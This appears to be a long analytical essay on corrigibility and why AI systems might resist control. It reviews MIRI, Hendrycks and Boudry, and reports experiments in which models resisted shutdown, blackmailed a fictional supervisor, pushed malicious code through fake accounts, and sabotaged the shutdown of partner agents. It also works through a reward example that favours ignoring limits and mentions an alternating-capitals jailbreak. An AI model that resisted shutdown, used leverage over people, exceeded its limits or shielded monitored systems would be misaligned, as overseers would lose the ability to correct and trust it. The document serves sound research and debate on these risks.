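Another approach, proposed in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025), is to build AI systems whose only final goal is to help a particular person, the principal, understand, guide and correct them. Such a system would look after itself, because it couldn't help the principal if it were broken, but it would stop at once if she told it to. It would let her rewrite its other goals, and it would have reason to protect only the goal of corrigibility.

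Potham and Harms illustrate this with a robot that finds a refrigerator door open. The owner may have left it open on purpose. If the robot closes the door by mistake, she can easily open it again, but if it leaves the door open by mistake, the food may spoil, which she can't undo. So the robot closes the door and tells her. It aims to preserve her ability to correct mistakes, and doesn't need to know what she wants done with the refrigerator.

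Corrigibility might reinforce itself. A system that is nearly corrigible would want its owner to find and fix its remaining flaws, and each correction would make it more corrigible. But an agent with some other goal that is slightly wrong has a reason to keep the mistake. Corrigibility reinforces itself only if the system starts close enough to being corrigible. A system that wants its owner to press the "correct" button as often as possible might resemble a corrigible one at first, and then resist having this goal removed.

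A purely corrigible system would also serve a bad owner. In one of Potham and Harms's examples, a system refuses its owner's order for a pamphlet denying the Holocaust. They label the refusal a failure of corrigibility, because the system is pursuing a goal other than keeping its owner in control. They propose vetting owners, holding them legally responsible, and adding technical limits that no order can override. But if the system itself enforces those limits, it must sometimes resist its owner, and corrigibility is no longer its only goal.

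Nobody knows how well the idea would work in practice. Essentially no experiments had followed up on the proposal by October 2025, when Wilbin interviewed Harms, who works at MIRI. In *AI corrigibility debate Max Harms vs Jeremy Gillen*, Gillen doubts that aiming for corrigibility would make a superintelligent system behave any better on an early attempt.

### Is corrigibility unnatural?

MIRI expects all such designs to become harder to sustain as AI systems grow more capable. In *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it argues that solving hard problems means finding plans nobody anticipated and getting round obstacles instead of giving up. An overseer's restriction is also an obstacle, so the skills that make a system good at its work would help it get round the restriction. MIRI calls corrigibility "anti-natural"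 for this reason, and expects that training a system to be both very capable and very corrigible would probably spoil one or both.

MIRI's second reason is that a system rewarded for behaving corrigibly in training may learn something that only resembles corrigibility in the situations developers tried. The difference might show up only once the system is powerful enough to do things nobody has tested.

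*Simplifying Corrigibility* replies that most of what people want from a corrigible system isn't unnatural. An ordinary goal can rank results and favor cautious actions that people can reverse. A system with this goal would have the same reason not to build a dangerous successor as not to start a nuclear war. Only the lack of resistance to shutdown and modification is hard to express in this way. This makes the engineering problem smaller, but it doesn't solve the resistance that the convergent account is about.

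Readers of that essay suggest a way to deal with this part too. If an agent's goal is to do whatever its owner wants, that goal stays the same when she changes her mind, so the agent has no reason to stop her from changing it. The essay's author replies that the agent might try to influence what she wants, or arrange to receive trillions of easy instructions every second. Like the agent with the button, it would accept every order but have a reason to influence which orders it received.

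Other critics question MIRI's picture of intelligence. In the comments on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, some point out that animals, people, companies and language models all differ from the ideal maximiser in MIRI's models, often because they follow rules or habits. One commenter also accuses MIRI of counting resistance in present AI systems as support for its theory while dismissing cooperation on the grounds that these systems aren't intelligent enough yet. If MIRI's claim concerns only superintelligence, neither kind of behaviour is much evidence for or against it.

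MIRI is right that the ingenuity an agent uses to get past an obstacle can also be used to get past an overseer. But an agent's skill at finding plans doesn't determine which plans it will consider. A chess player can search hard for a winning move without thinking of shifting a piece while her opponent looks away, because she doesn't want to win by cheating. The rules of chess are short and cover every position, though, whereas a rule against resisting correction would have to cover situations nobody has imagined. So the argument gives us good reason to expect corrigibility to be fragile in very capable systems, but it doesn't prove that such systems can't be corrigible.

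### Possible agents and likely ones

Some possible goal-directed agents would therefore accept control, so having a goal is not enough to make an agent resist. The convergent account is more plausible as a claim about agents that have long tasks left to finish, are confident about what they should achieve, and care about little else.

Customers will often pay for those same qualities. A company that hires an AI system to run a warehouse wants it to plan months ahead, act without constant questions and recover when something goes wrong. Each design gives up some of this. Agents with short-term goals need more supervision, uncertain assistants stop to ask, and neutral agents don't try to gain more time even when the work needs it.

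The same company also wants to be able to stop the system, and would be unlikely to buy one that locked managers out of the warehouse to keep itself running. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to train for obedience wherever customers can see it. They have less reason to train for it in rare or hidden cases, such as when a system leaves a problem out of a report because the manager would stop work if she knew.

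So developers are more likely to build partial versions of these agents than pure ones. Bounded tasks are the easiest to adopt because they need no new theory. Developers can combine them with some uncertainty and some respect for requests. Harms's warning applies to such mixtures, because any other goal that a system values for its own sake can give it a reason to resist. A mixed agent might usually stop when asked, but resist when stopping would mean losing something it had come to value more than obedience.

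## Does training make AI systems more or less likely to resist control?

Russell wrote the coffee robot's only goal into his model. Nobody does this for the AI systems that companies now sell. Most contain a language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, and developers train it instead of writing down its goals. Whether such a system resists control therefore depends largely on what its training rewarded.

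### What each stage of training rewards

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next word or piece of a word in an enormous amount of text. A training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make correct predictions more likely. This rewards only accurate prediction. A model that predicts prison memoirs well has learned how prisoners talk about their guards, but pretraining doesn't reward it for siding with either group.

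Next, developers train the model to take on the character of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. They use sample conversations that show this character, and judgments about which of two answers is better. This rewards answers that the judges prefer, and judges generally prefer an assistant that accepts correction. This stage should therefore make resistance less likely, at least in conversations similar to those used in training.

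Developers also reward models for completing tasks. A model might earn a reward, for example, for repairing a faulty program so that it runs. This favours whatever the model did to succeed, which can include patience and ingenuity but also ignoring an instruction that got in the way. Developers often combine this training with work on the model's character.

Selection continues after training, because developers decide which models to release and build on, and customers decide which ones to pay for.

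### Competition as natural selection

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) argued that competition between AI companies will produce self-serving AI systems even if nobody wants them. The biologist Richard Lewontin had set out three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. Hendrycks argued that AI systems meet all three, because companies build different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds.

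Hendrycks argues that a company is more likely to switch off an AI system that is easy to deactivate than one tied into its daily operations, so over time the systems still running will tend to be those that are hard to remove. He also compares a firm that tells its AI never to break the law with one that tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second firm's AI has more options, so it may bring in more money and other firms may copy it. He expects competition between companies and between armies to favour systems that deceive people, gain power and keep themselves running. He calls such systems selfish, meaning that they spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to.

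However, a system can be hard to remove without resisting removal, as when a company depends on its payroll system the day before payday. This is also true of web browsers, which Hendrycks uses as an example of evolution outside biology. Microsoft once prevented users from removing Internet Explorer, which helped to keep it in use, but the browser itself did nothing to prevent its removal, and people left when better ones appeared. Selection could favour resistance if some systems acted to make themselves hard to remove and their successors inherited that behaviour. For example, a system might persuade its operators that an easily accessible off switch makes it less reliable.

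### Who does the choosing

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied that developers are more like dog breeders than like nature. Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's three conditions, but it has mostly produced meek and obedient animals, because breeders kept aggressive dogs from reproducing. They call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and by this standard AI systems are domesticated. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. If developers weed out systems that seem deceitful or hungry for power, those traits make a system less likely to have successors.

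They don't think fierce competition changes this. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline.

Hendrycks anticipated part of this reply, arguing that people who select AI systems are under pressure, so they choose what keeps them competitive instead of what they would ideally want. On this view, calling the process breeding doesn't make it safer. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what buyers and regulators will reward. The airline example is weak evidence about failures that customers can't see, because air crashes make the news.

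Domestication doesn't guarantee compliance either. Boudry and Friederich point out that an army could select AI systems for lethality, much as some people breed dogs for aggression. In Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry notes that even after thousands of years of breeding, cattle, sheep and pigs still resist slaughter unless they are stunned first. He thinks AI systems should not have even a hint of this instinct. Developers have an advantage over farmers because they don't start with a wild animal that already wants to live. But a model learns from the writings of people who want to live before anyone selects it for good behaviour.

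### What a breeder can't see

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that developers of complex AI systems, like dog breeders, can observe behaviour but cannot directly see motives. It says that watching behaviour is a poor way to find rare catastrophic failures. For example, if a system resists its overseers in one task out of 10,000, a developer who tests it on 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no resistance. If customers then give it a million tasks, it will resist about 100 times.

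Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that breeders succeeded for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. That is true, but a breeder can usually tolerate an occasional bite. Breeders and AI developers also select for different things. A figure in HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* contrasts animal breeding, which has favoured traits that don't affect our control over the animals, with AI development, which favours cognitive ability. Breeding a cow to give more milk doesn't make it better at opening gates, but training a model to find faults in software may also make it better at getting past the software that confines it.

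A capable system might also work out what its developers are looking for and behave well only when they are watching. Boudry and Friederich call this objection close to circular, because a system would hide selfish motives only if it already had some. That is a good reply to the claim that selection among AI systems creates selfish motives from nothing. It is less reassuring if those motives can come from elsewhere, such as the text a model is trained on or the rewards it gets for finished work.

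### AI systems that copy themselves

Boudry makes an exception for AI systems that reproduce outside human control. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he compares them to pests and to bacteria that evolve resistance to antibiotics. People try to destroy them, and those best at avoiding destruction leave the most descendants.

Selection can quickly make evasive programs more common. Suppose 1,000 copies of a program are loose on the internet and 10 of them are good at avoiding deletion. In each round, people delete 90% of the ordinary copies and half of the evasive ones, and every survivor makes four copies of itself. The ordinary copies halve each round, while the evasive ones multiply by 2.5. After three rounds there are about 124 ordinary copies and 156 evasive ones. The programs don't need to have been given a desire to survive or to have reasoned about their goals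 for this to happen.

Boudry thinks AI systems are still a long way from evolving outside human control. Müller and colleagues are more worried, because AI systems have already copied themselves without being explicitly prompted to, and have made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They accept that this behaviour did not evolve. Copying alone doesn't cause evolution, since the copies must also differ in ways that their own copies inherit. But self-copying removes the developer's control over reproduction, and the comparison with breeding depends on that control. Boudry supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

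Even then, blind selection might not take over. Boudry and Friederich suggest that very intelligent systems would plan their own successors. These systems would be no easier to control, but their resistance would come from their goals rather than from natural selection.

### Rewarding a finished job

A developer who wants obedient systems may still reward disobedience by accident. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks and earns one point for each that it finishes. Ninety go smoothly. In eight, it meets a fault, such as a broken link. In the other two, it meets a deliberate limit, such as a folder it isn't allowed to open.

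Suppose a model is trained on 100 tasks and gets one point for each task it finishes. Faults block eight of the tasks, and limits on what the model may do block another two. A model that gives up at every obstacle scores 90. One that works around the faults but obeys the limits scores 98, and one that works around both scores 100. Because the score counts only finished tasks, training will favour the model that ignores the limits.

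The developer can deduct points for breaking a limit only when someone or something notices. If the deduction is five points, respecting the limits gives a higher average score only if the developer catches more than one violation in five. If she catches one in ten, a model that ignores both limits averages 99 points, which is still more than a model that respects them.

The model may also be unable to reliably tell a malfunction from a deliberate restriction, since both can produce the same error message. Training could then produce a general habit of getting past obstacles, much as animals can evolve a general dislike of control when judging each case takes a lot of effort. The model might treat an overseer who interrupts a task as another obstacle. But developers can also train the opposite habit by including tasks in which someone tells the model to stop and rewarding it for stopping.

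In another essay for Human Progress, Boudry proposes giving AI systems goals that apply only while they are running and are always subject to further instructions. He would add a rule that "any such resistance will set your reward function to zero". This is sensible, but the rule can penalise only behaviour that the reward function can detect, so a model that kept a spare copy of its work where its overseers didn't look would lose no reward.

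### A bundle of drives

The writer Scott Alexander thinks a model is unlikely to learn exactly what its training rewards, although we have assumed so far that it does. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*, he points out that evolution selected humans for reproduction, but people don't simply want to reproduce. They want sex, food and status, and some want a good coin collection. Millions choose not to have children because it would interfere with their careers.

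Alexander expects a similar jumble in an AI system that developers reward for office work and programming. It would have something like a drive to complete tasks, along with many habits and subgoals that only roughly serve that drive. He thinks these would probably include curiosity, power-seeking and self-preservation.

If he is right, persistence needn't come from a plan to survive. A system that has earned thousands of rewards for making software tests pass might go on retrying a failed test after its user has lost interest. It might keep looking for a way into a locked folder because finding ways in has usually worked. The same system could have an equally strong habit of doing whatever the user said last. Which habit prevailed would depend on the situation, so the system might stop at once in a conversation but carry on in the middle of a long programming job. The convergent account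 predicts a more regular pattern, in which resistance rises and falls with how much the agent stands to lose.

Developers then try to train good behaviour into this jumble of motives. In Alexander's worst case, the system only learns to say the right things, like an employee who gives the expected answers in a diversity course and keeps his old opinions. In a middle case, the system learns to behave well, but only in situations similar to its training. For a while, ChatGPT refused to explain how to make methamphetamine but would answer if the user typed the question in alternating capitals. Alexander suspects that systems may learn to behave well on short tasks but not on long ones, since nobody has time to run many training examples that last a year. Even in his best case, the system ends up with a scattered set of good motives that its other motives can sometimes override.

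Developers can look for such gaps and train them away one by one, but only if the system doesn't hide them. This is why Alexander thinks willingness to be corrected matters so much.

Boudry rejects the idea that current systems have drives. He argues that evolved creatures have goals that persist in every context, while a language model has narrow, temporary ones and will wait forever if nobody asks it anything. An idle model does indeed do nothing to protect itself, but people mostly need to interrupt a system when it is busy, and a narrow goal can be enough to make it carry on. He also describes the goals of AI systems as programmed, which fits a chess engine better than a language model, whose developers can only reward behaviour and see what the model learns. Alexander's view rests on an analogy with evolution, and he presents it as one rough perspective on a complicated field.

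### Stories about rebellious machines

In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the ship's computer, HAL 9000, kills most of the crew to stop them from disconnecting it, and pleads with the last astronaut as he removes its memory. A language model that reads enough stories like this will learn that intelligent computers in fiction often object to being switched off. During pretraining, this only helps the model predict fiction. It can start to affect the model's own behavior when developers tell the model that it is an AI assistant, because the model has already learned how writers expect such characters to behave.

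Fiction is only part of a language model's training text. The text also includes slave narratives, strike reports and prison diaries, which describe people resisting control for good reasons, and technical arguments that AI systems will avoid shutdown to finish their tasks. So if a model produces the argument that it can't fetch the coffee once someone has switched it off, it may have derived the argument itself or it may be repeating Stuart Russell's.

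In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how much such text matters by training four fairly small language models, with 6.9 billion parameters each, from scratch. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI, along with stories about evil machines. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's invented documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well.

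Tice and colleagues then gave each model 4,174 questions with two possible actions. The bad action, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources, was always one that could serve many goals. In one question, an AI system designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the system's own goals. The invented documents covered situations similar to those in most of the questions, but not those in a separate set of questions based on textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

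| What the model read | Questions similar to the invented documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

This is strong evidence that training text about AI affects how a model answers, as the imitation account predicts. The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones. A model that guessed would choose the bad action half the time, so the rise from 45% to 51% is hard to interpret, while a fall to 9% can't result from guessing. A fair amount of bad behaviour remained after most discussion of AI was removed. It could come from guessing, from discussion the filter missed, or from human stories about people who refuse to be controlled.

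All four models then went through the same character training. When a prompt also told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AI chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one that had read ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model that had read extra stories of bad behaviour also did better than the ordinary-text model. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has seen plenty of it. If so, removing every story about rebellious machines from the training data could be a mistake. Many of the study's examples of good behaviour described an AI system that considered doing wrong and decided against it.

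These models only chose between written options and weren't given tasks to carry out. Tice and colleagues also didn't train them with rewards for completing tasks, so the experiment can't show whether good habits learned from text would last through that kind of training.

### Teaching a model why

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tested similar methods on larger systems. In earlier tests with fictional dilemmas, some AI models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues investigated the cause in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), mostly using Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

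They concluded that Claude's character training had a gap because it consisted almost entirely of conversations, while in the tests the model acted on its own with tools such as email. In this unfamiliar setting, Claude seemed to treat the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and act the way it had learned to expect an AI to act in such a story. In one test it behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that it was no longer acting as the character it had been trained to be.

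Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations cut its rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations worked at least as well, even though in these the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. The model trained on these conversations also did better in a broader audit of its conduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on dilemmas close to the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it, but in situations very different from the test it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

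Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have, and on stories about AI characters that behave admirably. In one experiment this cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models could go through identical character training and still adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they had been trained on beforehand. Training a model to accept an instruction to stop may therefore teach it a general respect for people's right to decide, or merely a general habit of avoiding trouble, depending on its earlier training.

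Kutasov and colleagues found that these improvements lasted through further training with rewards, and they doubt that rewards caused the blackmail. But the further training used exercises meant to make the model harmless, so the result is much weaker evidence about rewards for finishing tasks. They also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training encouraged cheating.

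Kutasov and colleagues also warn that training a model on dilemmas close to a test can hide a problem without fixing it. In their experiments, such training made the model behave better in the test but not in separate automated audits. Developers who rely on it can no longer use the test to detect bad behaviour, and that behaviour doesn't become much rarer in general. This resembles Alexander's middle case, in which a model learns to behave well in the situations it trained on but remains unpredictable elsewhere. Teaching reasons seems to widen the range of situations in which a model behaves well, but developers can't yet tell by how much. They also keep giving their systems longer and more varied jobs, which take the systems further from the situations in which they learned to accept correction.

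## Do present AI systems resist control, and why?

Since 2025, several research groups have interrupted AI models mid-task to see what they would do. The best-known experiment comes from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would trigger its shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer later problems anyway.

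### A shutdown in the middle of a maths test

Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. He doesn't find this surprising, because the researchers had given the models a task and no reason to think that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. Russell's coffee robot would resist shutdown for the same reason.

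The researchers then told the models to allow shutdown. GPT-5 stopped resisting altogether and o3's rate fell to 2%, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72% of trials. When the researchers told Grok 4 to accept shutdown even if this interfered with its task, it resisted in 67% of trials. Its resistance rate fell to 2% only when they told it that this instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

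Thorstad concludes that the problem lies largely with one model out of thirteen, and that the results for the other twelve could count as evidence against widespread resistance. That is fair for the trials in which the researchers told the models to allow shutdown. But o3 and GPT-5 also resisted nearly every time without that instruction, and users are unlikely to give it when they assign an ordinary task such as sorting invoices. Thorstad's other cautions are stronger. The experiment used a single task, and nothing harmful would have happened if a model had carried on. All the results come from 2025 models, so the percentages don't describe the systems people use now.

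### An unclear order, or a reason to finish?

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, suspected that it was simply unclear to the models which instruction took priority. They built a similar test and ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro, another 2025 model.

| Version of the test | How often the model accepted shutdown at once |
|---|---|
| Shutdown warning comes as a surprise | 7% |
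| Model knows beforehand that it should allow shutdown | 84% |
| Model also knows that this comes before everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| As above, and its operators will wipe it and install a newer model | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to hand in answers early, so the 7% in the first row doesn't mean that Gemini resisted 93% of the time in Palisade's sense. They ran the last three versions 500 times each with o3 and o4-mini, and both models always complied. This doesn't rule out rare resistance, since a model that never resists in 1,000 runs could still have a true resistance rate of up to about 0.3%.

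Gemini's written reasoning supported their explanation. In a third of the runs where it did not comply at once, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. When it had been told beforehand to allow shutdown, the share rose to 89%. The maths problems were trivially easy, so a sudden threat of shutdown could look like the real puzzle. An escape room player told that taking a key will end the game might also suspect a trick.

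Palisade's researchers agree that the models were mostly trying to finish the job, and point out that they never claimed to have found a will to survive. The remaining disagreement is about what the clearer instruction did. It may have removed a confusion. Or the model may have understood all along that shutdown would stop it from finishing, but given more weight to an explicit order than to the maths. In that case it still had a reason to resist, but the order outweighed it.

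We could tell these possibilities apart by making the task more important while keeping the order equally clear. If the model was only confused, it should keep complying. If it was weighing the order against the task, it should resist again when enough depends on finishing.

Where a model's goal comes from affects how far people can rely on instructions to limit it. A user who gives a model a goal in writing can include a limit in the same message. A goal that the model carries from one job to the next would be harder to limit, because she may not know that it exists. Even for goals she sets herself, she would have to anticipate each form of control that might interfere with them. An instruction to allow shutdown doesn't tell a model to accept an audit or a change of plan. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that their wording might fail in a modified version of the test, and they think the original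 behaviour points to a real danger of accidents.

The version in which operators wipe the model helps test whether models value survival for its own sake. Gemini, o3 and o4-mini accepted permanent replacement as readily as an ordinary shutdown, which is evidence against a strong desire to survive. But Rajamanoharan and Nanda added the threat of being wiped only after giving the model the clearest possible order to comply, so they showed only that any such desire was too weak to overcome the order. Adding the threat to the version with 84% compliance, where the rate had room to fall, would have been a better test for a mild desire.

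### Blackmail in a fictional company

In one scenario that Lynch and colleagues (2025) used to test AI models, Claude 4 could read a fictional company's emails and work out from them that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at five o'clock. According to Thorstad, the model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

In the maths test, the model always had a task to finish. Lynch and colleagues also ran a version of the blackmail test that gave the model no explicit goal and included emails saying its replacement would have exactly the same goals. Most of the models they tested still blackmailed the supervisor. An agent that cared only about results should have had little reason to resist such a replacement, just as Bostrom's program lets its owner delete it once a copy is running elsewhere.

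Some of the models' written reasoning can be reconciled with the convergent account. One model objected that nobody could verify the claim about its replacement's goals, and an agent that doubts its successor's goals has a reason to avoid being replaced. But other models hardly considered the replacement, or went straight to claiming that self-preservation was critical. Lynch and colleagues suspected a mixture of causes, including faulty reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the whole setup.

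Explicit warnings against harmful behaviour didn't reliably stop the blackmail either, although a clear instruction had worked well in the maths test. The warnings covered conduct in general, whereas Rajamanoharan and Nanda told the model exactly what to do when the shutdown message arrived. Together, the results suggest that instructions work best when they specify the situation in advance.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, offer a different explanation, that the models were playing a part. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. They point out that the blackmail story put the model under strong pressure and closed off other ways to reach its goal, as Lynch and colleagues acknowledged. A story with an affair, a deadline and a single means of escape leads fairly directly to blackmail. Summerfield and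 colleagues compare a language model to an actor who plays a gangster, because we can learn very little about what the actor wants or how he behaves at home from his willingness to break legs on stage.

The role-play reading fits later work by Kutasov and colleagues, who found that Claude behaved worse in one test when the AI in the story had a different name. But it offers limited comfort, because a model with access to a real email account can send a real threat while playing a character. The reading mainly changes our predictions. If it is right, blackmail should depend on how closely a situation resembles a thriller, and should be much rarer in dull offices. Claude Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour in the blackmail test can't settle whether the reading is right, because that model had trained on very similar dilemmas.

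### The lesson of the talking apes

Summerfield and colleagues think this research repeats the mistakes that ruined an earlier attempt to find human abilities in apes. In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a young chimpanzee called Washoe and taught her 132 signs of American Sign Language. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and people took this as evidence that she could combine words into new meanings. Francine Patterson taught a gorilla, Koko, more than 1,000 signs and declared in 1978 that language no longer belonged only to humans.

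The psychologist Herb Terrace began with similar hopes for a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky. Unlike the others, Terrace recorded every exchange between Nim and the trainers and counted the signs. The trainers turned out to be prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's most famous long sentence was a 16-sign jumble of repeated demands for an orange. Nim had probably learned that signing rapidly brought food or tickles sooner. After Terrace published his results, funders withdrew from the field.

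A popular anecdote in research on AI scheming, in which a system secretly pursues goals that people don't want, is that GPT-4 hired a human worker online to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and told him it was a blind person. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested the hiring site and did the browsing for the model. Goodall and Boehm faced a similar difficulty in interpreting behaviour at Gombe, where they had to decide what a chimpanzee's bark from a treetop meant.

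Their criticism that studies lack control conditions applies more directly to shutdown experiments. Nobody would be alarmed if a model wavered between two desserts after being told to recommend one and then hearing that the other was better. They argue that a model wavering between finishing its maths and shutting down may be doing the same thing, and that only the story about shutdown makes it sound sinister. Researchers could check by giving models equally contradictory instructions about something harmless.

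But some of Palisade's results show a strong lean in one direction rather than wavering. Without an order to allow shutdown, three models carried on about nine times in ten. Grok 4 still carried on in 67% of trials after the researchers had told it that shutdown came first. It might just be bad at following instructions that conflict with its main task. The dessert test would reveal this, so it is still worth running, even though it probably wouldn't explain everything.

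A Palisade researcher has also responded to the suspicion that the team cherry-picked its results. He said that with enough effort, people could find wording that brings out or suppresses almost any behaviour, so it matters how hard they looked. His team, he said, had found shutdown resistance in roughly the second setup it tried, then spent much longer varying the wording to see where the resistance persisted. He agreed that showing resistance can occur isn't enough, and that researchers still can't explain when a model will resist.

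The series of tests by Rajamanoharan and Nanda is close to what Summerfield and colleagues ask for. Most steps change only one part of the situation, and the series includes a case with no conflict. The results support a fairly mundane explanation, but that doesn't explain the results of other tests, and the blackmail study still lacks a comparison of this kind.

Summerfield and colleagues also complained that contrived stories reveal little about how often models misbehave in ordinary use. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) recounts a later incident that went beyond a story. During an AISI test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. AISI reported no resulting harm. When its researchers replayed the scenario, they told the model that the target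 was a real and uninvolved person, but this didn't reduce the attacks.

Nobody was trying to switch Mythos 5 off, so the incident isn't evidence of shutdown resistance. But it makes it less likely that models misbehave only when they can detect that no real person will be harmed. AISI had turned off some of the model's usual safeguards for the test, so even this incident doesn't show how often such behaviour would occur in normal use.

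### Protecting another system

Computer scientists at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz reported in 2026 that leading models would also use deception and sabotage to keep people from turning off other models. Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers called this "peer preservation" and that nobody had documented it before. The behaviour became more common when a model knew that other models were part of the scenario.

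Researchers in Stuttgart and Oxford then studied groups of agents. AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026) reports that they asked agents to monitor another system and shut it down if necessary, and that the agents tried to obstruct their partner's shutdown in 38.3% of cases. One agent called a shutdown "murder" if it destroyed the data behind a system's memory or identity. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Stuttgarter Forscher Thilo Hagendorff entdeckt* (2026), an interview with one of the researchers, instead gives 38.3% as the share of agents that sabotage their own shutdown, but the other reports describe agents protecting a partner.

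*KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre Abschaltung* (2026), in the German magazine ZUERST!, gives the most detailed account of the controls. The magazine is partisan, so the details deserve some caution. The article reports that the agents had no task that the shutdown would have endangered. Sabotage became more common as the number of agents rose and as the shutdown became more final. Explicitly banning sabotage and describing the shutdown as routine each made it less common but did not end it.

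An agent that cares only about finishing its work has no obvious reason to protect another agent from shutdown. If the agents' job was to supervise a partner and switch it off when necessary, obstructing the shutdown meant failing at that job. The convergent account could still explain the behaviour if each agent expected to need its partner later, or feared that it would be shut down next. But an agent would gain from such an alliance only if it had some continuing goal, and these agents apparently had little to gain.

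The imitation account explains this more easily. Human writing is full of people who hide a friend from the police or refuse to fire on prisoners. The Stuttgart and Oxford researchers think the agents were reproducing behaviour and arguments from their training data. In a second Fortune article (2026), the California researchers similarly suggest that models may have learned the human instinct to protect loved ones, and even strangers. They add that models might have a general aversion to harming other agents, or "AI solidarity".

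An aversion to harm could come from character training as well as from human stories. Developers reward models for being kind and refusing to hurt people, and a model might extend this behavior to other models without anyone intending it. It would then resist control because it had applied a good lesson too broadly. This explanation doesn't assume that the model wants to survive or has a task to finish, and it predicts that models would protect a partner even when doing so left them worse off.

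Another possible explanation is caution. Developers train models to be careful with actions that can't be undone, such as deleting files. An agent with this habit would hesitate most when a shutdown was final and destroyed data, which matches part of the Stuttgart pattern. Researchers could test this by asking agents to erase an ordinary database with no AI in it. If the agents obstructed that just as often, it would be a mistake to attribute their resistance to solidarity. An agent's use of the word "murder" wouldn't settle the matter, because a model can give a dramatic justification for a cautious habit.

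An AI supervisor that protects the system it should be checking is no use as a safeguard, whatever the cause of that behavior. This matters because developers and users typically rely on one advanced agent to check another's actions and written reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

### How the three accounts fare

The contingent account predicted that AI systems would not resist control under any wording. This prediction about behaviour has failed, though the account's supporters can still say that models acquired the trait from humans. The table compares the main results with the other two accounts.

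| Result | Convergent account | Imitation account |
|---|---|---|
| Some models resist shutdown in the middle of a task | Expected | Possible |
| Models accept shutdown once the task is done | Expected | Possible, if nothing in the scene suggests rebellion |
| Models use blackmail although their replacement has the same goals | Unexpected, unless they doubt the claim | Expected, because the scene resembles a thriller |
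| Agents protect a partner with no task at stake | Unexpected, unless they need the partner | Possible, if they have learned to protect others |
| Agents obstruct less when shutdown sounds routine | Unexpected, unless the wording changes what they expect to lose | Expected |

The imitation account seems to fit the evidence better, but partly because it rules out so little. Human writing contains both rebels and loyal servants, so supporters of this account can find a precedent for almost anything a model does. The convergent account is easier to refute because it predicts that resistance will end with the task. Three models behaved that way in every run, which supports the account, although they also complied fully in the middle of the task when the order was clear enough.

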